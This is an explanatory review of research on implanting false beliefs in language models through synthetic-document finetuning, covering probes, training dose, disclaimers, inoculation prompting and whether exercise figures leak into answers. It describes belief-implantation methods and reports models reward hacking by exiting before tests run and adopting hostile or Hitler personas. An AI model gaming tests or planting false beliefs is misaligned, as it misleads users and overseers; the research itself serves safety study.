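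Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on ordinary knowledge, using 200 statements that put real things into categories, some correctly (a Colombian airline is a company) and some wrongly. They then gave the probe multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims, once with the false answer filled in and once with the true one. A question counted as evidence of belief only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false. Most claims passed, but the most egregious did not. Claims also passed in the prompted models, which abandon them under pressure, so a "true" reading from a standard probe does not show that a belief will last.

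An adversarial probe is a harder test because its training examples include implanted claims, so it can learn whatever distinguishes them. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and also used 20 topics for which they implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true claims are a control, because without them a probe could succeed just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

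| Class | Under challenge, after finetuning | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Mostly kept | Reads as true | Fails to detect any of the claims |
| Before the cutoff | Mostly kept | Reads as true | Fails to detect 3 of 5 |
| Subtle | Mostly kept | Reads as true | Detects them as false |
| Egregious | Often dropped, especially when the model has to criticise a text | Mixed | Detects them as false |

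Models defended the subtle claims, but their activations for these claims still differed from those for real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues warn that this difference may not reflect disbelief, since training could have left other differences between the claims and real knowledge.

To find out what an adversarial probe was using, researchers broke it down with a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme. They measured how closely the probe's direction lined up with each feature and inspected the 20 strongest matches by hand. Some were unsurprising, such as features for conspiracy theories and false statements about geography. Another feature, whose activity pushed the probe towards "false", responded to hypothetical scenarios that defy physics, such as hitting a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light or circling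 the moon at a snail's pace.

Slocum and colleagues suggest only that implanted claims may be represented similarly to hypotheticals, and they repeat that the difference does not necessarily indicate disbelief. Another group of features responded to things being normal or conventional, probably because the synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than web pages do. The analysis also covers only one probe on one small model, and the examples of the hypothetical feature are absurd what-ifs, so a realistic exercise about a bakery might not activate it at all. The finding does suggest that language models have some internal representation of hypothetical content, which they would need in order to keep a number marked as hypothetical.

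### Dose, plausibility and model size

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to see how much text it takes to implant a belief. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, belief in the subtle and before-cutoff claims was high on direct questions, while belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked equally well for plausible claims. For an egregious claim about a programming habit, belief was 80% when training used 40,000 different documents once each, but 50% when it repeated 2,000 documents many times.

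A million tokens is a lot of text, equivalent to some 20,000 copies of the bakery exercise, which is roughly 50 tokens long. Gaber and colleagues' models needed only about 300 short mentions, or 6,000 tokens, to learn inventions that nothing contradicted, such as Arqous. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Gaber and colleagues trained all the weights during pretraining, whereas Slocum and colleagues adjusted a finished model with LoRA. But overturning something a model has already learned probably takes much more text than teaching it something new.

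How plausible the model found a claim before training predicted fairly well whether it would later believe the claim. The researchers gave the original model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option and recorded the log probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 claims, this log probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in later belief on most tests (an r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a relatively weak predictor.

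A hypothetical figure like the 900 kWh in the bakery exercise would probably be easy to implant, because it is plausible and a model may have seen little other text on the subject. The comparison with synthetic documents is limited, though, because those documents present their claims as fact, while the numbers in an exercise are only hypothetical.

In tests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, belief in six implanted claims stayed level or rose with model size. Belief was also strong in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which the researchers had to finetune on invented conversations because OpenAI offers no way to train on plain documents. Among the open models, Llama 70B showed the strongest belief, possibly because the researchers had developed their method on it. Gemma and Qwen scored about 20% lower on some tests.

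### Why egregious claims stay brittle

A model finetuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. When the researchers gave it a passage containing the same law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. It had evidently kept the correct law as well, and the wording of the request determined which one it used.

This is unsurprising, since 20 million tokens of synthetic documents are less than a seven-hundred-thousandth of Llama 3's pretraining data. Finetuning can make a model more likely to answer an ordinary question with the false law without removing the many associations it already had with the true one. Those older associations may then decide the answer when the model is asked to find errors or compare the two worlds side by side. In the side-by-side test, neither finetuned nor prompted models showed much belief in egregious claims. When models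 changed their answers during longer reasoning, they usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. Putting a disclaimer at the top of every training document weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

This account is an interpretation, since the experiments did not trace how the two laws compete inside the model. If it is right, the protection comes from the volume of correct text and covers only subjects that have a lot of it.

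### Claims that appear only in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid finetuning a model separately for each claim. They put one false sentence in a marked place in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and counted the model as believing it only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt in its answer or reasoning. Without special training, the model met this standard on 9% of simple questions. When it went along with a claim, it nearly always cited the prompt as the source. This is the desired behavior for a model that reads "suppose" in an exercise.

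In a test of push-back, a user asked whether the claim was accurate, then objected twice. The untrained model, given the claim in its prompt, asserted it at the start and still held it at the end in 0.6% of conversations, or about 2 in 320. This measure is strict, because a model that rejected the claim at once also counted as not holding it. Slocum and colleagues used elaborate prompts chosen for their persuasiveness, and their prompted models accepted claims more readily at first. In both experiments, though, models rarely held on to a claim from the prompt after it was challenged.

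Further training can reduce a model's usual caution towards claims in a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger finetuned the model on documents about roughly a thousand claims, with each document preceded by its own claim in the marked place. The model learned to treat whatever appeared there as true, including claims it had not seen in training. It now held them in 47% of the push-back conversations. Another round of training, which rewarded the model for using claims without mentioning the prompt, raised this to 55%, though they point out that such a reward could teach a model to hide the source without believing the claim any more deeply. On simple questions, belief rose from 65% with 100 training claims to 86% with 10,000.

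The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations using a Jacobian lens, which translates the activations at a middle layer into the words they make more likely. Before finetuning, an average of 0.53 of the top ten words at the end of a false claim in the prompt were words such as "false" or "wrong", compared with 0.007 for a true claim. After a model was finetuned on documents about a claim, the average was only 0.006 for that claim but 0.32 for false claims used to train other models.

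The lens result seems to contradict the results from Slocum and colleagues' standard probes, which classified prompted falsehoods as true. The difference could come from the prompts, since a single sentence is less persuasive than a carefully chosen system prompt, or from the models and measurement methods. The lens result is more consistent than the probe results with how prompted models behave when a user objects.

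### Beliefs that pass the tests and still mislead

These tests all examine a model after finetuning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examines whether an implanted belief also influences what the model learns next. It studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to reward hack in training can start to misbehave in other ways too. Adding a line to the training prompt that describes the exploit as acceptable prevents much of this wider misbehavior.

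Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect before the model learned to reward hack, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The finetuned Llama 3.3 70B passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, including the debate. After it learned to reward hack, however, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. In a control experiment, documents linking reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, a connection the original model lacked, did shape later learning as intended.

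Jose and Stastny infer that synthetic documents at this scale can add an association but do not easily override an old one, even when the model's answers suggest otherwise. They used one model and one training environment, and the claim they implanted was an attitude towards a practice, which may behave differently from a fact about ovens. If the inference carries over to facts, models are again most likely to absorb invented figures on thinly covered subjects, where there is no old association to displace.

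Implanting one claim can also change a model's other beliefs. A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, describes probe measurements on two small models. The 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. The 8-billion-parameter model left unrelated beliefs largely unchanged but did not always adjust the related ones.

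Sutradhar and Roger found a broader side effect in 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each finetuned on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including famous fictions such as Hogwarts and names the researchers had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the made-up things a 0.8% chance of being real. Finetuning on the unrelated documents raised the average to 34%. For famous fictions, the figure rose only from 0.2% to 6%, and the models remained confident about real things. Training on invented material that reads as fact seems to have made the models more likely to accept other inventions as real, particularly those that no text had identified as fiction.

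## What happens when the text says its content is false

Warning that a document is false does surprisingly little to stop a language model from absorbing its content as fact during finetuning. Mayne and colleagues named this effect "negation neglect" in a 2026 paper that this account does not draw on. Language models handle such warnings well when the document is in the prompt. If every document about the Kansas vote opened with a warning that the story is false, a person who read them would learn only that somebody had made up a story about Kansas.

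### Disclaimers on documents and in chats

Slocum and colleagues added a disclaimer to the top of each document from their main experiments and finetuned models on them as before. The shorter disclaimer was one sentence calling the text "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. The longer version also summarized the invented world and pointed out which parts of it were false.

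Either disclaimer reduced the model's belief in egregious claims but hardly changed its belief in the more plausible ones. A model could be trained on tens of thousands of warnings that a story was invented and still assert it.

A more conspicuous warning, which announced "a fake document from Makebelievistan", worked no better. Invented conversations, such as one in which an assistant recommends baking cakes at 450°F, implant a claim about as well as documents do, provided the model trains on both sides of the conversation. A warning at the start of the user's message or the assistant's reply again weakened only the egregious claims, though it worked slightly better in the user's message.

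| Training text | Added wording | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | One sentence saying that the document is false | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Documents | "A fake document from Makebelievistan" | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Documents | Several sentences identifying the false parts | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Chats | A warning in the user's message or the reply | Weaker for egregious claims only |
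| Documents | A summary of the false world and an instruction to pretend it is true | None for egregious claims, partly weaker for others |
| Chats | The false world and an instruction to pretend, in the system prompt | None for any class of claim |

When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily picked out the disclaimers and identified the content as false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents on most topics as very likely machine-written, often nearly as likely as documents that carried a warning. The model still learned from the documents. Slocum and colleagues also finetuned a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining how synthetic document finetuning works, then implanted the false claims. The earlier training did not reduce the model's belief in those claims.

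Finetuning on invented documents can weaken a model's ability to recognize them as invented. Models trained on the Kansas story rated documents about it as more realistic than ordinary web pages. Asking a trained model which of its training texts were invented would therefore be a poor way to find them.

Slocum and colleagues see two possible interpretations. Either the model does not use its ability to recognise falsehood during training, or it recognises the documents as false and absorbs their content anyway. Both are plausible because the training loss has no term for truth, so it does not penalise the model for storing a sentence that the model would classify as false when prompted.

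A more natural label might work better than a flat denial, since pretraining text contains plenty of fiction with an author's name on it. In an informal experiment posted on a forum, naming a known fiction writer as the source, or having an expert reject the claim, reportedly reduced the model's belief far more than simply stating that the document was false. But the experiment is weak evidence for any kind of label, because it tested a single claim and its author later attributed the result largely to differences in phrasing and to the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim.

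### Training a model to pretend

One kind of wording did keep the model from believing the claims. Slocum and colleagues finetuned it on chats that each began with a system prompt describing the false world. The prompt called the facts false and told the model that it "must pretend as if these facts are true" during the conversation. The assistant's lines still asserted them. When the researchers tested the model without the system prompt, they found that the training had not implanted even the plausible claims.

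A similar instruction had a weaker effect in documents. A preamble summarised the false world and told the model to pretend, for the sake of the document, that it was true. This prevented belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered belief when the model compared descriptions of the true and false worlds. It did not fully prevent belief in the other claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may be less critical of text in document form.

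The chat result is the most important clue to why disclaimers fail, because it shows that a model can train on false statements without coming to assert them. But the exception is narrow, since each chat had to include a full description of the false content, which somebody had to identify and write down beforehand.

### Baselines from a smaller model

Penman measured the effect of disclaimers on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, as a baseline for a remedy that alters the training updates. Each document had strongly worded disclaimers before and after it. One disclaimer described its scenario as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end".

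The table shows the share of answers that resisted the invented content, meaning they were coherent and treated it as false. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test set | Invented content | Finetuning | Resisted, no disclaimers | Resisted, with disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | The singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics | 656 steps | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
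| Dentist | A dentist named Brennan Reeve Holloway in Portland | 656 steps | 0.30 ± 0.20 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Novelists | 24 novelists who do not exist | 20 steps for each | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Mixed | 50 made-up things from 50 different fields | 20 steps for each | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |

The Sheeran and Dentist runs each used about 10,000 documents on a single subject, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Every five steps, Penman saved the model and had it answer five questions about the claim. The scores are averages over the last 13 of these checks, from step 600 onwards. GPT-5.5 judged the answers with a separate rubric for each question, because a generic rubric missed indirect signs of belief. For example, a model might list Sheeran among the medallists without saying that he won.

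An answer counted as "absorbed" if it presented the claim as true or built on it, for instance by inventing opening hours for the dentist's practice. Other categories covered incoherent answers and answers that also named the source of the invented content. In the long runs, the model at first answered neutrally, like the untrained Qwen, then shifted towards presenting the claims as true as the documents accumulated, and the disclaimers did little to slow this shift.

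In the Novelists and Mixed runs, Penman finetuned the model separately on each subject for only 20 steps, using one paragraph and five paraphrases of it. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was ten times that of the long runs. Penman chose this schedule to match the conditions under which the remedy had been developed, so these runs don't realistically represent how a model learns about a novelist in ordinary training. Qwen3-8B itself judged the answers from these runs, with spot checks by hand and by a stronger model.

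The disclaimers helped only on the Mixed set, and only slightly. On the Dentist set, the model resisted less with disclaimers than without them, but the score without them varied too much between runs to conclude safely that disclaimers reduce resistance.

The low scores for invented people may also overstate what the model learned from the documents. Language models often make up details about unfamiliar names, as Zucchet and colleagues found, and some of Penman's questions assume the invented content is true, so an untrained model might also answer as if it were. Penman gives no resistance score for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the 0.99 shortfall on the Novelists set comes from finetuning. The comparison between training with and without disclaimers is more reliable, because any tendency to make things up affects both.

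The Sheeran result also suggests that the one benefit Slocum and colleagues found does not always hold. A pop singer winning an Olympic sprint is about as outlandish as their egregious claims, yet the disclaimers made no difference. This could be because the model was smaller, the documents were different, or the claim concerns a recent event instead of a law of physics. A disclaimer may therefore not reliably protect a model even from absurd claims.

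### What a disclaimer would have to change

Suppose a training document warns that everything in it is false and then states that a bakery's ovens use 900 kWh a day. Training raises the probability of "900" in that context, which can be called c. The harm comes if it also raises the probability of "900" in another context, c′, such as a user's question about bakery ovens. For one small step of plain gradient descent, calculus gives the approximate change:

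Δ log p(900 | c′) ≈ η (g(c′) · g(c))

η is the learning rate, and g(c) is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight affects log p(900 | c). The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The change is large when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. A disclaimer can therefore limit the change in the user's answer by making g(c) smaller or turning it away from g(c′).

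There is no obvious reason for "this document is false" to change what the model learns from the text that follows. The disclaimer doesn't help the model predict that the next number will be 900, so the model still has just as much to learn from that number. The model also probably processes a sentence about ovens in much the same way with or without a warning above it. This reasoning follows from how gradient descent works, but none of these experiments measured the gradients of documents with and without disclaimers, so it does not establish which of the following explanations is right.

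### Too few words of warning

Penman raises the question of whether disclaimers fail because they contain so few tokens compared with the rest of the document. For example, a one-sentence disclaimer of about 20 tokens makes up about 4% of a 500-token document.

The disclaimer's share of the training signal would be even smaller if its wording never changed. Once the model gives each of the 20 tokens a probability of 0.99, their combined penalty is about 0.2, compared with 0.7 for a single word elsewhere in the document that the model gives a probability of 0.5. After the first few hundred documents, the disclaimer would have almost no direct effect on the weights.

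In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a disclaimer with several sentences of detail was no better than a single sentence at keeping models from absorbing plausible claims as fact. Penman's disclaimers, placed both before and after the text, also failed. Neither paper varied the length while keeping the message the same, so a disclaimer's length relative to the text may still matter somewhat.

A more basic difficulty is that a generic warning contains no information about ovens or Kansas. A model that learns to predict the warning learns how such warnings are worded, but not the correct answer to a question about either subject, even if the warning is repeated a hundred times.

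### Weights shared between contexts

A model uses the same weights to process a training document with a disclaimer and to answer a user's question without one, so training on the document can change the answer. This explanation has the most direct evidence.

Part of that evidence comes from the main experiments by Slocum and colleagues, in which every synthetic document began with a short prefix. The prefix made the model less likely to bring up the subject where it wasn't relevant. The model could also have learned to assert the false claim only after the prefix, but it gave the false answer without the prefix when asked about the claim directly. The prefix therefore affected when the model mentioned the claim far more than whether it treated the claim as true.

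The same researchers also finetuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, without the prefix or the web pages. They ran 2,000 unrelated web texts through the model before and after finetuning and took the average difference in its activations. When they translated this difference into words, many were about the implanted claim. When they added more of the difference to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling the synthetic documents. Finetuning had evidently changed how the model processed text unrelated to the claim, though adding web pages to the training data reduced this effect.

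Sutradhar and Roger wanted their model to believe a claim only when it appeared in the marked place in the prompt, and they came closer to keeping claims in one context. They tried three learning rates. With the claim in the prompt, all three produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. When the claim was absent, belief stayed at the untrained model's level only at the lowest rate, 6 × 10⁻⁵. At two and four times that rate, the model asserted the false claims even without them in its prompt.

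A low learning rate was not enough by itself. The training data also included ordinary requests, paired with the original model's answers, in which the marked place was missing, empty or contained an irrelevant fact. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on the documents alone in a separate comparison, the claims leaked into answers without the marked place at a rate of 0.56 at the lowest learning rate and 0.77 at the highest.

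As with the bakery exercise, a model can predict labelled text equally well whether or not it connects the claim to its label, so only other training text can teach it to make that connection. The model was trained on the documents with disclaimers alongside ordinary web text, but few random web pages would mention the 2022 vote in Kansas.

High learning rates may have made the disclaimers in Penman's short runs look even less effective than they are. Those runs used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the highest that Sutradhar and Roger tried. But the disclaimers also failed in the long Sheeran and Dentist runs, which used only 5 × 10⁻⁵. Learning rates are hard to compare across training setups, and the marked place contained a claim, not a warning. These results therefore suggest that a context can confine a belief, but they don't show that a disclaimer would.

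Shared weights explain how a belief can spread beyond labelled documents, but not why an instruction to pretend stops it from spreading, since the model uses the same weights in both cases.

### A role that absorbs the update

Slocum and colleagues propose that the instruction to pretend puts the model into a role, and that training then changes "a roleplay-like portion of the model's cognition" instead of the part it uses to answer truthfully. In the formula, the instruction would turn g(c) away from g(c′). This conjecture fits their results, but they did not trace the mechanism inside the model.

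Experiments on behaviour provide related evidence. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained without a system prompt, the model picked up both habits. Adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example largely kept the Spanish from becoming a general habit. When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

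The technique also worked on a more serious problem. Finetuning a model to write insecure code can make it express hostile views in unrelated conversations. When Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, the finetuned model still wrote insecure code but showed almost none of this hostility once the prompt was removed.

The wording had to match the behaviour. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors gave protection, while a similar prompt saying only that the model writes code for users did not. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as a substitute for the instruction to speak Spanish. (A character named Alice, who used capitals, worked less well.)

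Adding a sentence to the training text does not by itself confine learning. Tan and colleagues think that a suitable prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less pressure on training to change the model as a whole. For example, "You always speak in Spanish" leads a model to predict Spanish text. An ordinary disclaimer lacks this effect, because "this document is false" does not lead a model to predict that the Kansas amendment passed by 52% to 48%.

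The comparison is limited because a model that can already write Spanish needs only a prompt to do so, but it can't predict a newly invented fact unless the prompt contains it. Tan and colleagues studied habits and attitudes, so it is uncertain how far their explanation applies to knowledge.

### The story was already in the prompt

A simpler explanation for the success of the "pretend" chats is that their system prompt contained the whole false story, so the model could predict the assistant's lines by copying from it. The gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct token approaches 1. If "900" already has a probability of 0.95 because the prompt mentions it, storing the number in the weights reduces the loss only slightly. On this account, g(c) becomes smaller without any need for a role.

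Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a strong effect of this kind in *New News*. They wrote 75 invented but plausible news items, such as one in which mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. A model with the news in its prompt wrote questions and answers about each item, and the researchers finetuned Qwen models on them. The finetuned models learned a good deal and could work out, for example, that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. But when each training conversation began with the news item, the models learned almost nothing from the same questions and answers. This held for every model size the researchers tried.

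Park and colleagues call this "contextual shadowing" and suggest that the earlier statement makes the later text unsurprising. Their finding makes the "pretend" result much easier to explain. It may also explain why Slocum and colleagues' chats with only a warning still implanted plausible claims, since a warning that a conversation contains falsehoods does not specify what they are.

The experiments with documents complicate this account. The longer disclaimer that Slocum and colleagues used also summarised the false world, which should have made the rest of each document easier to predict, but it did not stop the model from absorbing plausible claims. A preamble with a similar summary and an instruction to pretend worked better. The instruction therefore seems to help in addition to the summary, unless other differences in wording explain the result. The documents may also have contained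 many details missing from the summaries, which would have left the model plenty to learn.

Sutradhar and Roger never told their model to pretend. They put a claim in its prompt without calling it false, and in the right conditions the model did not assert the claim when it was absent from the prompt. A belief can therefore be confined to a context without an instruction to pretend. Predictability and role may both contribute, but the present evidence cannot separate their effects. A cleaner test would use the same chats with the same false story in the system prompt, but present the story as fact. If the model still did not believe the story afterwards, the role would be unnecessary.

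### What remains after pretending

A model may have learned something about a claim even if it leaves the claim out of its ordinary answers. Slocum and colleagues removed the instruction to pretend before testing, so their results do not show whether the model would return to the false story if a user restored that instruction. Experiments on behaviour suggest it might.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes finetuning GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. During training, the system prompt included an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, the persona did not appear when the finetuned model had no system prompt. With the training prompt restored, the model identified itself as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for a model finetuned without the prompt. Training with the prompt had made the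 behaviour depend on it. The paper also tests a second, quite different prompt and cautions that its results illustrate a range of outcomes, not a regular pattern.

Other prompts can bring back a suppressed behaviour too. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could make a model trained on insecure code behave badly again, although its training prompt had said nothing of the kind. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two behaviours on Qwen2.5 models of two sizes and found that a prompt was more likely to revive a behaviour if it put the model's activations in a state close to the one from training. This similarity predicted revival better than similar wording did. The evidence is only correlational, and it again concerns behaviour rather than facts.

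If invented facts work the same way, a model trained to pretend that Kansas voters removed abortion protections would normally give the true result of the vote. It might still give the false result to a user who asked for help with a novel set in Kansas, because writing fiction is similar to the pretending it was trained to do.

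## Worked examples and hypothetical figures

The "suppose" in a textbook exercise is weaker than a disclaimer that a document is false, because it only lets the author use a number without vouching for it. A direct test would be to finetune a model on many such exercises and then ask it an ordinary question, such as how much electricity a bakery's ovens use. A limited search found no experiments that finetune models on "suppose" passages, though one may exist. Tests with exercise values or placeholder data (the dummy entries in forms and templates) may exist too.

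The search found tests of hypotheticals in the prompt. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2022) gave five pretrained models sentences such as "if cats were vegetarian, cats would eat" and measured whether they preferred "carrots" or "fish". The hypothetical opening shifted models towards "carrots". This shows that they could follow a supposition in the prompt, but not what they would learn from training on the same sentence.

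The closest evidence on made-up numbers comes from experiments with another purpose. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted in models are full of invented figures, and their published transcripts show the models repeating some of these figures in answers.

### Invented numbers in the transcripts

The cake claim is itself a number, which the training material repeats often. One example chat gives 450°F four times, lists benefits such as a dark crust, and recommends a real textbook, *Professional Baking*, as a source. When the finetuned model made rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, the judging model was instructed to count an answer as belief in the false claim only if the answer contained a specific false detail, such as 450°F or a quarter cup of vanilla. An answer that discussed the energy consumption of commercial ovens without giving a temperature counted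 as ambiguous.

A finetuned model can repeat a number that was only an incidental detail in its training text, as happened with the false claim that traders favour Fibonacci prices. The description of the invented world mentions the 23% improvement at the Swiss hedge fund, Aurelius Capital, just once, near the end. The figure is incidental because the claim would be equally false if the fund had gained 12%. But the finetuned model included the exact figure in its advice on the Master of Finance curriculum, along with an analysis of 14 million trades from the same description. When another prompt asked for the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance, the model used the 23% again to explain growing demand for such programmes.

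The model reached its estimate of $66 million by multiplying 14 programmes by 68 students and by $64,350 in annual tuition, reducing the total for a completion rate of 87%, and adding $12.7 million for research partnerships. None of these inputs appear in the description of the invented world. The invented 23% figure made the estimate look better supported, but the model did not use it in the tuition calculation, so any effect it had on the result was indirect.

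Something similar happened with Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The main false claim was that an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration had unanimously endorsed the drug. Alongside it was an invented trial result, a 37% reduction in functional decline. The model offered this result as a recent example when a user asked how the agency evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. When asked to help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it wrote a scene in which a doctor reviews trial results showing the same 37%.

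A model can evidently pick up an incidental figure along with the main claim and apply it to related subjects. These are selected transcripts, so they don't show how often this happens. They also don't show that a model absorbs numbers it has seen only once. All 40,000 documents for a claim come from a single description, so a figure in that description could appear with the same value in thousands of them, though Slocum and colleagues give no count.

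### What sets an exercise apart

Exercises by different authors use different figures. One author's bakery uses 900 kWh a day, another's 400 and another's 1,250. If 1,000 exercises use 20 different values equally often, each value appears 50 times, and a model that had learned the exercises perfectly would give each a probability of 5%. Synthetic documents, by contrast, nearly all agree, and this affects how strongly a model believes them. Slocum and colleagues began one experiment with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the invented world, supported it only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents to improve different qualities. Belief rose substantially when the documents became more consistent with the invented world or supported it more directly, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

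A model should therefore be less likely to absorb any one figure when exercises use different ones. It is more likely to absorb conventional values that many authors reuse, such as an interest rate of 5%. The "[Name Here]" result also gives some reason for caution about placeholder data, because an obvious sign that a document is a template apparently does little to stop a model from learning its content.

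Exercises also usually describe "a bakery" without naming it. In the recall mechanism that Zucchet and colleagues described, a name works like a key in a lookup table. Only invented documents mention "Arqous", but "bakery" appears in very many other texts, so 900 would be one weak association among many. The model would also have to generalise from one unnamed bakery to bakeries in general. If an exercise names a company, that name is a much better key for recalling the number.

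However, few texts give the daily electricity use of a bakery's ovens, so a model has little competing knowledge about it. This is the main reason to expect that a model could absorb the 900 more easily than the 450.

The word "suppose" might help slightly more than a disclaimer does, because it can make the next number easier to predict. A model that has read many exercises can expect a convenient round number, since one often follows the word. If "suppose" raises the probability of "900" from 0.001 to 0.02, the loss on that number falls from 6.9 to 3.9, which leaves the model less to learn. This is speculation based on the form of the loss, and the effect would be much weaker than that of the "pretend" prompts, which contained the whole false story.

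Sun and colleagues found that a word was more likely to spill into other contexts if the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand. This fits the idea that a predictable number does less harm. If a model treats three-digit numbers as single tokens, there are only 1,000 of them, so a round one will often exceed that threshold where the text calls for a three-digit number. An absurd figure would be more likely to spill. Words also spilled much less across themes. For example, a color word spread to other questions about colors far more than to questions about countries or jobs. If numbers behave similarly, a strange figure for a bakery might turn up as the electricity use of a laundry but probably not as the population of a town. Even for words, though, the pattern varied between models. In PaLM 2, words the model memorized more strongly also spilled more, but Llama and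 Gemma showed no such link.

The damage should be smaller still for two reasons. A written solution repeats the 900, but the model can copy that number from the question, so the repetition teaches it little. A model that can multiply can also work out the answer, $5,400, instead of having to memorize it as an arbitrary number, so better arithmetic should make a model less likely to absorb the answers to exercises.

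The other feature applies to exercises in chat form, where developers commonly train only on the assistant's replies and leave the user's messages out of the loss. The 900 in an exercise posed by the user then produces no training signal of its own. Slocum and colleagues found that leaving out the user's messages weakened implanted beliefs. In pretraining, by contrast, every token on a textbook page contributes to the loss.

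### How many copies would it take?

The bakery exercise and its written solution come to about 100 tokens, so it would take 10,000 to 50,000 copies to reach the 1 to 5 million tokens that a false claim typically needed. Even 50,000 copies would be only one part in three million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but a single exercise is very unlikely to appear that often, especially since developers remove exact duplicates. If the same threshold applied everywhere, hardly any textbook exercise could give a model a false belief.

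However, the number of separate texts may matter more than their length in tokens. The same experiments needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and if so, that many exercises would be enough. Experiments with less demanding tests, or with subjects unknown to the model, needed far less data.

| Experiment | What the model came to do | Training text | Equivalent in 100-token exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
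| Slocum and colleagues, counting tokens | Assert a false claim | 1–5 million tokens | 10,000–50,000 |
| Slocum and colleagues, counting documents | Assert a false claim | 2,000–10,000 documents | 2,000–10,000 |
| Gaber and colleagues | Choose an invented fact from four options | About 300 mentions | About 300 |
| Penman | Treat a made-up person or thing as real | 6 short texts, over 20 steps | 6, each repeated a few times |
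| Sun and colleagues | Use a word in the wrong contexts | 3 presentations | 3 |

The rows differ in the model, the training method and the strictness of the test, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, there is good reason to expect a lower threshold for figures on which a model has no existing answer, because most of the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted had to displace one. The model had no existing answers about Penman's invented novelists, and six short texts on each appeared to be enough, though the training may not account for all of that result.

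Bakery ovens fall in between. A model's training data probably contains few daily totals for them, but some information about the power of commercial ovens and the length of a baker's day. The model also forgets between copies, so the example must appear a minimum number of times. The threshold of Chang, Park and colleagues puts that minimum at 50 to 200 appearances. A sensible guess for the number of copies needed ranges from hundreds to tens of thousands, which is too wide to say whether a popular exercise is a risk.

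### Absorbed figures and fabricated ones

If a model answers "900 kWh a day", it may have absorbed the figure from the exercise. It may also have fabricated it, producing a plausible number that it had never read in that context. Or it may have made a reasonable estimate, since three ovens that each draw 30 kW for ten hours use 900 kWh. The answer looks the same in all these cases.

The numbers in the Fibonacci transcripts have different origins. When a user asked for a better trading algorithm, the finetuned model wrote code with price levels of 0.236, 0.382 and 0.618. On the next line it set "neural activation coefficients" of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The description of the invented world includes the price levels but not the coefficients, which the model may well have fabricated. The price levels may not have come from the synthetic documents, though. A copy of the model edited with AlphaEdit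 listed the same levels, plus 50% and 78.6%, without using the false claim. The original model had presumably learned these levels from ordinary writing about trading.

Slocum and colleagues also published answers to the tuition question from three versions of the model.

| Version of the model | Programmes | Students in each | Annual tuition | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on synthetic documents | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66 million |
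| False claim in the prompt | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23 million |
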